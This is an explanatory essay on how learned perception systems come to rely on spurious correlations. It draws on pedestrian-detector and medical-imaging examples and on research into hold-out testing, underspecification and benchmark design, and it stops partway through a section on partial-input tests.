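# Verifying Learned Perception Systems for Spurious Correlations

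## Coincidental features and how perception systems come to rely on them

A learned perception system is software that turns sensor data, such as camera images or X-rays, into labels or detections, using rules fitted to examples during training rather than written by a programmer. Cars use such systems to find pedestrians, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. To train one, developers collect images, people or other software label each image with the right answer, and a program adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs mostly match the labels. One of the X-ray networks described below has about seven million parameters.

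Each adjustment is small. The program runs an image through the system, compares the output with the label, computes a number for the size of the error, called the loss, and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Over the whole body of training examples the aim is the lowest average loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th image, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the system and $\ell$ the loss. The formula has no term for why a label is right. Using any feature of the image that helps predict the label will lower the average loss, whether or not that feature is related to the object.

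### Essential and coincidental features

An essential feature is a property of the input that makes the label correct wherever the system is meant to work. For example, the shape of a human body is an essential feature for the label "pedestrian". A coincidental feature accompanies the label in the collected data but may not accompany it when the system is in use. Suppose the developers took most of their pedestrian pictures at crossings. The painted stripes are then a coincidental feature, their association with the label in those pictures is a spurious correlation, and a learned rule that relies on them is a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), lists backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as typical examples of coincidental features. Researchers have studied much the same problem under other names, including dataset bias,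 simplicity bias and group robustness.

Nobody can sort features into essential and coincidental by looking at the images alone. Someone first has to specify what the system is for and the conditions in which it is meant to work, which engineers call its operating domain. For example, a detector that relies on the stripes of marked crossings to detect pedestrians could perhaps be adequate for a car confined to a factory site where people may walk only on those crossings, but it would be dangerous on public roads.

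Pairing each label with each value of a coincidental feature divides the data into groups, four in the crossing example. Suppose a collection of 1,000 images holds 480 pedestrians at crossings, 20 pedestrians away from crossings, 480 empty roads without a crossing and 20 empty crossings. A system that labels an image "pedestrian" whenever stripes appear gets 960 right, or 96%. Its 40 errors all fall in the two small groups, and it misses every pedestrian who is away from a crossing.

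A detector that recognised bodies would score higher still, so training does not force this outcome. But stripes look much alike from one street to the next, while people vary in pose and clothing and are often half hidden behind parked cars. According to Ye and colleagues, training that minimises average loss will favour a coincidental feature when it correlates closely with the label and is easier to learn than the genuine one. Once the detector can classify 96% of the images correctly from the stripes, the other 40 images add little to the average loss, and the pressure to learn anything further is weak. Ye and colleagues trace most spurious correlations in their survey to how people selected the data: too few examples to tell rival explanations apart, some groups heavily over-represented, or chance in the sampling.

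### Names for the bodies of data

AMLAS is the University of York's published method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, distinguish development data, internal test data and verification data. Developers create the model from the development data and check candidate models against the internal test data, and they may repeat these steps many times. The verification data stay hidden from the developers and are used to test the model only after the developers consider it fit for release. Unlike the developers, the people who gather the verification data are tasked with looking for realistic ways the model might fail. A verification set is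 an annotated body of such data used to decide whether the model passes or fails.

In machine-learning papers, "validation" data usually means the part of the development data on which developers compare settings and decide when to stop training. Hawkins and colleagues note in a footnote that their "development data" covers both training and validation data in this sense. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, call the validation data "tune" data and note that "validation" is another common name for it. A safety engineer who reads that a model performed well "on validation data" should not take this for an independent check, because the developers picked the model partly for its score on those images. The internal test data are usually a random hold-out from the same collection, which is a weaker safeguard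 than it sounds, for reasons given in the next section.

### The tank story and Clever Hans

The best-known example of a shortcut is probably fiction. In the version that the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly classified all of another 50 of each. It then did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

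In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and found that almost every detail varies. In the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 tellings, which seem to have fixed the story in print, the tanks were in sunshine. Other versions involve American tanks versus Russian ones, plywood dummies, the angle of the shadows, or two rolls of film developed differently. None of them leads back to a primary source. The story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk about a tank-detecting network. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending such a talk some fifty years earlier and suggesting that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. The one tank project Branwen could find from that period, by Laveen Kanal and N.C.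 Randall, appears to have discarded overall brightness when processing its aerial photographs, and Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

Branwen accepts that biased data are a real problem but thinks the legend exaggerates it. He argues that if such data regularly made deployed systems useless, people would cite the many real cases instead of a story from the 1960s. It is fair to expect real cases, and the medical ones below partly meet that expectation. One of them concerns an approved product, though none of the systems was useless.

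Clever Hans was a real horse that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof in the early 1900s. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly in the 56 trials where he could still see the questioner, and 6% in the 35 where he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number.

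### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

The three medical cases date from 2018 and 2019, and their figures describe networks of that time. The first concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the trapped air out. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

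The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. The coincidence arose from ordinary hospital practice, since the collection included X-rays of patients who had already been treated, under the same label as those who had not. The network did worse on the untreated patients, who are the ones whose lives are in danger.

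A gap of this kind does not by itself prove that a network relies on the drain, because cases without one might be harder to see or have worse labels. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports the same pattern for newly trained classifiers in two collections, with AUCs in one comparison of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Even among patients who did not have a pneumothorax, the model's confidence in the diagnosis was higher when a drain was present, which difficult cases cannot explain. The drain has since become a standard test case, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses it with deliberately skewed training data and test data balanced across all four groups.

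Testing the network at another hospital might not expose this shortcut, because doctors nearly everywhere insert drains after diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warned that a model that relies on such a habit of medical practice may generalize well to new sites and still have little clinical use. The association fails in the emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has treated them.

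### Surgical ink around skin lesions

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before cutting it out, so photographs of melanomas are more likely to show ink than photographs of harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether ink affected the diagnoses of a network approved as a medical device in the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified skin images. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it, and afterwards cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

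| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Specificity, the share of benign moles that the network correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when ink was present. The lesions were the same, so harder cases can't explain the drop. The extra melanoma that the network caught with ink is not an improvement, because the ink raised scores overall. The AUC barely reflects these changes because it depends only on how the lesions rank against each other, not on whether each score crosses the fixed threshold that determines a patient's result.

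The results for the cropped pictures are harder to interpret. The network raised 3 false alarms on them, against 17 on the unmarked pictures, so cropping must have done more than remove ink. It may also have removed other things at the edges that had been raising scores, or it may have helped by making the lesion fill more of the frame. Winkler and colleagues suggest only that the network may have come to associate ink with melanoma because markings predominated in the melanoma training images. That seems likely, but the experiment shows that the network relies on ink without establishing why.

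### Hospital marks in pneumonia X-rays

In the third case, the coincidental feature was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, used for inpatients too unwell to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled them from radiologists' reports counted even a mention of possible pneumonia as positive. In the pooled data, any feature that revealed which hospital an image came from therefore also helped predict the diagnosis. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

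A network trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates explained the drop, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

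| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates are equal, the two scores nearly agree. As the rates diverge, the score at the familiar hospitals rises and the score in Indiana falls. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital to help predict pneumonia.

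A second network, trained only to identify the source hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Ye and colleagues cite the pneumonia example as one where networks rely on such tokens "instead of learning the pathological features of the disease". The 2018 results support a weaker claim. The pooled network still had AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospitals, where knowing the hospital is no help, so it had evidently learned something about lungs. The token also wasn't necessary for identifying the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the tokens would not have hidden which hospital an image came from.

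Using data from a single hospital would not have removed the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish X-rays of inpatients (41.1% pneumonia) from those taken in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered only when they inspected the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

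## Why a test on held-out training data cannot show what the system relies on

Before training, developers usually set aside a random part of the image collection and later score the system on it. This random hold-out test detects a system that has only memorised its training images. A good score is also fair evidence that the system will do about as well on further images gathered in the same way, but those images will contain the same coincidences.

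This version of the crossing example has 10,000 images, half of which show a pedestrian. Stripes appear in 98% of the pedestrian images and in 2% of the others. An alternative to the stripes rule recognises human bodies and makes mistakes on 3% of the images in every group.

| Group | Images in the collection | Expected in a 2,000-image hold-out | Stripes rule correct | Body rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
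| Pedestrian, stripes | 4,900 | 980 | 100% | 97% |
| Pedestrian, no stripes | 100 | 20 | 0% | 97% |
| No pedestrian, stripes | 100 | 20 | 0% | 97% |
| No pedestrian, no stripes | 4,900 | 980 | 100% | 97% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 98% | 97% |

If the body rule's mistakes fall at random, developers who pick the rule with the higher hold-out score will pick the stripes rule in more than 97 of every 100 hold-outs of 2,000 images. A larger hold-out makes this wrong choice even more likely.

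Now suppose someone gathers new images in which stripes appear in half of the pedestrian images and half of the others. Both rules are the same as before, but with this new mix of groups the stripes rule is right only 50% of the time, while the body rule still scores 97%.

Using both cues would not help much. In the original collection, the stripes rule is right about 60% of the time when the two rules disagree, so the best way to combine their answers is to follow the stripes rule. A real network weighs graded evidence instead of yes-or-no answers and would probably use both cues, but training still rewards it for relying on the stripes.

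### Perfect and imperfect coincidences

The example is an instance of a general limit. For any two rules $f$ and $g$, and images drawn from a given collection process,

$$\mathrm{acc}(f)-\mathrm{acc}(g)=\Pr(f \text{ right}, g \text{ wrong})-\Pr(f \text{ wrong}, g \text{ right})$$

Both terms on the right involve only images on which the rules disagree, so the gap in accuracy cannot exceed the share of such images. If the rules agree on every image the collection process can produce, that share is zero and the rules have equal expected error. They also get identical scores on every sample of any size drawn from that process.

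When a spurious feature coincides perfectly with the presence of a pedestrian, a test on held-out training data strictly cannot show which of the two the system relies on. If stripes appeared in every pedestrian image and in no other, a system that looked for stripes would give the same answer on every held-out image as one that recognized human bodies without error, and no analysis of those answers could distinguish the two systems.

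*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) proves a version of this for systems that predict a video's sound. In its model, an event, such as a cup hitting the floor, determines the sound, while appearance, such as colour or material, affects only the picture. If every event in the training data has its own appearance, a rule that reads the appearance has the same training error as a rule that reads the event.

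They then used synthetic data with eight events and eight appearances, and varied how often appearance was linked to the event in training. On test data without this link, an ordinary model's error rose slowly from 0.0013 when 50% of training examples had the link to 0.0026 at 95%, then jumped to 0.18 at 100%. On test data that kept the link, the error stayed between 0.0010 and 0.0012, and it was lowest at 100%, where the error on the other test data was highest.

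A few counterexamples do not always protect a system. They did in this experiment because a model that learned the event could predict almost perfectly. In the crossing example, the body rule fails on 3% of images and the stripes rule on only 2%, so the counterexamples are too few to make the body rule more accurate. Xu and colleagues also tied appearance perfectly to half of the event classes and left the other half free. When the coincidence was broken, the model's error was 0.0488 on the tied classes and 0.0012 on the free ones. A collection can therefore be adequate for most objects and still provide no evidence of what the system uses to detect one of them.

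When the coincidence holds in 98% of images, the limit is practical. A 2,000-image held-out set contains about 40 counterexamples: 20 pedestrians away from crossings and 20 empty crossings. The stripes rule would get none of these right, and the body rule about 39. But nobody has labelled the images for stripes, so nobody can pick out the 40, and failing on all of them lowers overall accuracy by only two percentage points. The radiologist who recorded chest drains in a test set of X-rays did this kind of labelling, but only after he had noticed which patients the network missed. Such labelling works only for a coincidence that somebody has thought of, and twenty images per group give a rough estimate at best.

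Some ordinary ways of collecting data make an irrelevant feature match the label almost perfectly. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, describe medical speech collections in which researchers recorded the patients in one room and the healthy volunteers in another. A system can then classify the recordings by the sound of the room instead of by signs of illness in the speech. If the test recordings come from the same collection, they write, "the problem will not be seen in the results".

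If 98% of the pedestrians the system encounters in use will also be at crossings, a 98% score accurately predicts its average performance. The association is still spurious, because the pedestrians the system misses are all away from crossings, and a car that brakes on this rule would endanger all of them.

### Models that score alike and behave differently

In the crossing example, the wrong rule scores best. Often several rules score about the same, and something other than the score determines which one the developers get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline (the whole procedure that leads from training data to a finished model) underspecified if it could return many different models that have similar error on data like the training data. Which one it returns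 may depend on details that nobody chose for a reason, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting parameters and other chance elements of training.

One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, the early growth rate of infections is $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ gives growth of 0.2 per day, as does setting $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second under 5%. Testing on held-out early case counts would not help to choose between them.

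D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, which comes from a conflict built into the data. In a structural failure, the model with the best hold-out score has to use the coincidental feature. They count reliance on the surgical ink around skin lesions as a structural failure, because a surgeon's decision to mark a mole may draw on information that the photograph lacks. The crossing example is also a structural failure, since the stripes rule scores 98% and the body rule 97%. If the two rules were equally accurate, the example would be one of underspecification, because the data would not favor either rule.

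If the data force the shortcut, a second model from the same pipeline should have the same defect as the first. If the data leave the choice open, models from one pipeline should perform alike on the held-out data but differ in new conditions. To test this, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection, varying only the seed and starting values in the final training on ImageNet. They tested all the models on corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

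| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | ResNet-50, standard deviation | BiT, mean accuracy | BiT, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet hold-out | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

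Accuracy varied between ResNet copies more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the hold-out. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about ten points apart on the pixelated images. The hold-out score gave little help in finding the better copies, because its correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On ObjectNet, the ResNet copies had similar scores, but two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on the hold-out. Some of this disagreement is expected from models that misclassify three out of four images.

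These figures show that training did not fully determine the models' behaviour, but they don't show that any model used a shortcut, because pixelation is not a coincidental feature. The team's experiment with language models gives more direct evidence. They trained 100 models of the same design and measured how strongly each model's judgements about sentences with "a man" or "a woman" correlated with the share of women in the occupation mentioned. This correlation, a measure of the model's reliance on the gender shortcut, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed, even though all the models agreed well with human ratings on a sentence-similarity task, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

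The medical tests were smaller. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the copies assigned nearly the same probabilities to their diagnoses on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the new type. Ten copies of a skin-disease network also varied in accuracy within groups of patients with the same skin type. Most of that variation could have been sampling noise, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

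A verification result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the developers retrain with the same code and images but a new seed, the new model may rely on the stripes more or less than the one that passed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing required behaviour directly with what they call stress tests. A later section describes three kinds of stress test.

### When data can separate the two kinds of feature

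Several collections of data may reveal which features are essential even if a single collection can't. Invariant learning methods compare data from different environments, such as hospitals or cities, to find features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible in a simplified mathematical setting, where the label depends linearly on the essential features and all noise follows a bell curve.

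Their first result is that no amount of data will identify the essential features by this method if the relation between the coincidental features and the label is the same in every environment. Images from five cities are no better than images from one if photographers in all five stood at crossings. A random split of one collection is the extreme case, because it is designed to make the two parts alike.

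When the relation does vary, the number of samples needed from each environment grows in proportion to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of essential ones, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments, and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the coincidental relation differs between them. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. A few cities where pedestrians cross in very different places may therefore be more useful than many similar ones. However, every coincidental feature must vary between environments, because large variation in one, such as stripes, does not compensate for another that stays fixed.

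The experiments fit the theory reasonably well. In synthetic data, increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of essential features correctly identified from 20%, about what random picking would give, to 100%. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, ordinary training gave 68% accuracy on the worst group when the background was strongly correlated with the kind of bird, and 84% when the researchers removed the correlation. Waterbirds doesn't satisfy the theory's assumptions, so this result illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

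Zhou and colleagues also show that the essential features may be impractical to find even with enough data. If a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, then in some cases trying every combination of features would find the essential ones but no efficient algorithm could. In their synthetic tests, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. The theoretical result is a worst case that rests on an unproved assumption, and it may have little bearing on features as conspicuous as crossing stripes.

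Xu and colleagues instead change the coincidental feature and leave everything else alone. They prove that if a system must give the same output whatever the appearance, the best remaining rule is the one based on the event, though they admit that this is close to true by definition. The approach also depends on knowing the coincidental feature, altering it without disturbing the event, and covering all such features. If the intervention covers only some of them, a system can go on using the rest.

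Both approaches need something a random hold-out does not provide, either environments that differ in the right way or someone who knows which feature to change.

### Accuracy on the line

Across many benchmarks, hold-out scores predict performance on new data very well. This is a serious empirical objection to the argument so far, because scores that revealed so little should be poor predictors. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks, and scored each on held-out data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source. When they plotted one score against the other, on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

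The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.88 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 among the others. Many researchers have taken this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, and that the way to do better on new data is to do better on familiar data.

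A straight-line relationship between hold-out accuracy and accuracy on new data is better evidence of how models rank than of how accurate each one is. Every model can be much less accurate on the new data, and a verification team needs to know whether one particular model is good enough. Miller and colleagues also compared models of very unequal quality. Over such a wide range, a better hold-out score usually means a better model. This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that the score is little use for choosing among nearly equal models, which is the choice developers normally face close to a release.

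The 2021 study also found exceptions. In a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new one. The differences persisted when the team averaged each model over ten training runs. Heavy use of artificially altered training images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

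More fundamentally, the new data may contain the same coincidence as the old data. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector test it in a second city, where the photographers also stood at crossings. Models that are better at spotting the crossings' stripes will do better in both cities. A plot of each model's accuracy in one city against its accuracy in the other will show points neatly on a line, even if every model is a stripe detector.

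*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is normal. It derives the conditions under which a change of data exposes reliance on coincidental features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the coincidental correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data. Most of the leading benchmarks that the 2025 study audited still show accuracy on the line, so they are poor tests of the weakness that researchers use them to study. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) passes on the practical advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to be wary of averages.

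This reply seems right but incomplete. A benchmark in which the coincidence always holds can't show whether shortcuts are harmful, so the audit leaves open how often models in real use depend on them.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

A second reply is that harmful shortcuts are already visible in existing benchmarks if one doesn't average over all the images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OODSelect to look for them. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a different source than the training data.

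They first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same familiar data, up to 4,200 for one benchmark, and record each model's hold-out accuracy. They then run every model on every new image and note whether the answer was right. The last step is to search for a set of $S$ new images on which the models with the best hold-out scores do worst. Trying every set is impossible, so the program gives each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise

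$$\mathrm{corr}\big(a,\,b(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here $a$ is the list of the models' hold-out accuracies, $b(s)$ is the list of their accuracies on the weighted images, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The second term keeps the set's size close to $S$.

The researchers suggest reporting the largest set whose correlation is −0.3 or lower, and the table gives those sets for the six image tests. The last two columns are checks. One gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it. The other gives the ordinary correlation on an equally large set of the images that the models most often got wrong.

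| New data | All images: number and correlation | Selected images | Correlation on selected images | Rank correlation on selected images | Correlation on most-missed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new institution | 71,433; 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838; 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722; 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
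| Wildlife, new camera location | 6,122; 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Everyday objects, new source | 2,656; 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929; 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The most striking result comes from chest X-rays, where the task was to say whether an image showed any abnormality. Over all the images from the new institution, models with better hold-out scores did better, with a correlation of 0.85, but on 77% of those images they tended to do worse. The overall gains must have come mainly from the other 23%. The paper gives the correlation on the 77% as −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in another, so its exact strength is uncertain. At 50,000 images the correlation was −0.83.

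The method searches an enormous number of possible image sets for a negative correlation, so finding one proves little by itself. To guard against a chance result, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models into three groups, using 60% to choose the images, 20% to tune the search and 20% to compute the reported correlations. A reversal that depended on quirks of the first group would not carry over to the last. They did not split the images in the same way. The results therefore show that these particular images cause good models of this general kind to make mistakes, but not whether new X-rays from the same institution would show the same reversal.

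Sets drawn at random kept the strong positive correlation, so using fewer images does not by itself cause the reversal. For the X-rays, the reversal also appeared, though more weakly, when the researchers chose the images using some families of network and tested other families. The paper's claim that the selected images are not simply the hardest ones is convincing for the X-rays and for hospital 4, where the most-missed images kept a strong positive correlation. It is less convincing for the wildlife and everyday-object sets, where the most-missed images also gave a negative correlation and the difference between the two correlations is within the margin of error at these sizes. At hospital 5 and for the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a minority of extreme models produced the reversal.

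Even a solid reversal does not necessarily come from a shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative. Wrong labels could have a similar effect here, because a better model will more often contradict a wrong label and be marked down for it. But general-purpose models that match images to text, which the team used without training them on the benchmark, showed positive correlations on the selected images (0.94 for the X-rays). This counts against wrong labels as the whole explanation, because they should have lowered the scores of the better models in this group too. The team cautions that the positive correlations do not mean such models are robust, since the models may have seen the benchmark images during their own training.

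No one has identified the coincidental features responsible. The selected X-rays had nearly the same share of normal cases as the full set (39% against 38%), but differed in the patients' sex and race and in how often certain conditions and medical devices appeared. Those differences are only clues, because the team did not alter any of the features to see whether the models' answers changed. The team also asked other AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the answers were unreliable. For example, one suggestion for the everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic".

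According to the abstract of the conference version, the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, where an earlier version had "is often". The weaker wording fits the evidence better and is enough to answer the objection, since a high average on new data may hide a large set of images on which the apparently better models are worse. A verification team can also avoid the doubts about selection altogether by choosing images by a named feature, such as the presence or absence of stripes, before anyone has run the system on them. The system's errors then cannot affect which images are in the test.

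## Listing the coincidences to test for

To choose verification images by a named feature, a team needs a list of suspected features. If nobody on the team thinks of painted stripes, nobody will photograph pedestrians away from crossings. No known method produces a complete list, but several produce useful partial ones. These methods tend to miss different features, so they are worth combining.

### Reviewing how the data were collected

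The easiest first step is to find out who took the images, where, when and with which sensor, what software did to the files afterwards, and who labelled them using what information. Reviewers need these answers separately for each label, because a feature can help predict the label only if it differs between the classes. A camera used for every image can't be a shortcut, though the system may still fail on images from another camera. But if the pedestrian images came from a purchased collection and the empty roads from the company's own test drives, the camera, country, season and file compression could each be a shortcut.

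Mixing sources in this way caused problems during the pandemic, when developers built hundreds of tools to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and most of the models learned systematic differences between those sources, such as the patient's pose (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023, *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*).

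Records of how the data was collected will reveal only some of the coincidences. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates coincidences that the sampling creates from those that exist in the world. A photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds comes from the sampling, and checking the image sources should expose it. But waterbirds do spend more time near water, so even a random sample would link them to water backgrounds. Finding that link takes a reviewer who knows about birds, just as checking a pedestrian detector takes one who knows how people use roads.

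Where the records exist as data, reviewers can measure how closely each recorded feature goes with the label. One common measure is Cramér's V:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(\min(r,c)-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of possible values for the feature and the label, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the group counts are from those expected if the feature and label were unrelated. V ranges from 0, for no association, to 1, for the strongest possible association. In the 10,000-image crossing example, V between stripes and pedestrians is 0.96. A high V is a reason for concern, but a low V is weaker evidence that there is no problem, as the camera studies below show.

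Reviewers can also borrow from hazard analysis. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes CV-HAZOP, a technique that combines a physical parameter of the scene or equipment with a guide word. For example, combining "light source intensity" with "more" gives the hazard of overexposed objects. Most hazards found this way are just difficult conditions. Overexposure becomes a coincidental feature only if it occurs more often with one label than the other, perhaps because the crew photographed pedestrians at noon and empty roads at dusk.

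Another way to find coincidences to test for is to look at the system's past mistakes. A radiologist came across the chest drains that way, and SpuriVerse, a benchmark covered in the next section, also started from a model's errors.

### Tests on partial input

In a partial-input test, the testers remove the part of the input that makes the label correct and check whether the rest still predicts the label. They might cover every pedestrian, train a new predictor on what remains, and score it on images it was not trained on. If it does better than guessing, the background contains information about the label, and a system trained on the full images could be using it.

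For speech, Ferrer and colleagues describe training a predictor on only the silent parts of the recordings. Silence contains no signs of illness in the voice, so if the predictor succeeds, the recordings of patients and healthy volunteers differ in some other way, such as the channel or the background noise. The simplest version of this test uses only the file's metadata, such as the camera model, the time or the source. Ranking X-ray patients by hospital alone, as in the pneumonia study, was in effect such a test.

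"Better than guessing" means better than the best guess available without looking at the input. Ferrer and colleagues point out that 90% accuracy is worse than useless when 95% of the samples belong to one class. With 2,000 held-out images split evenly between two labels, guessing scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a score of 55% would be hard to attribute to chance.

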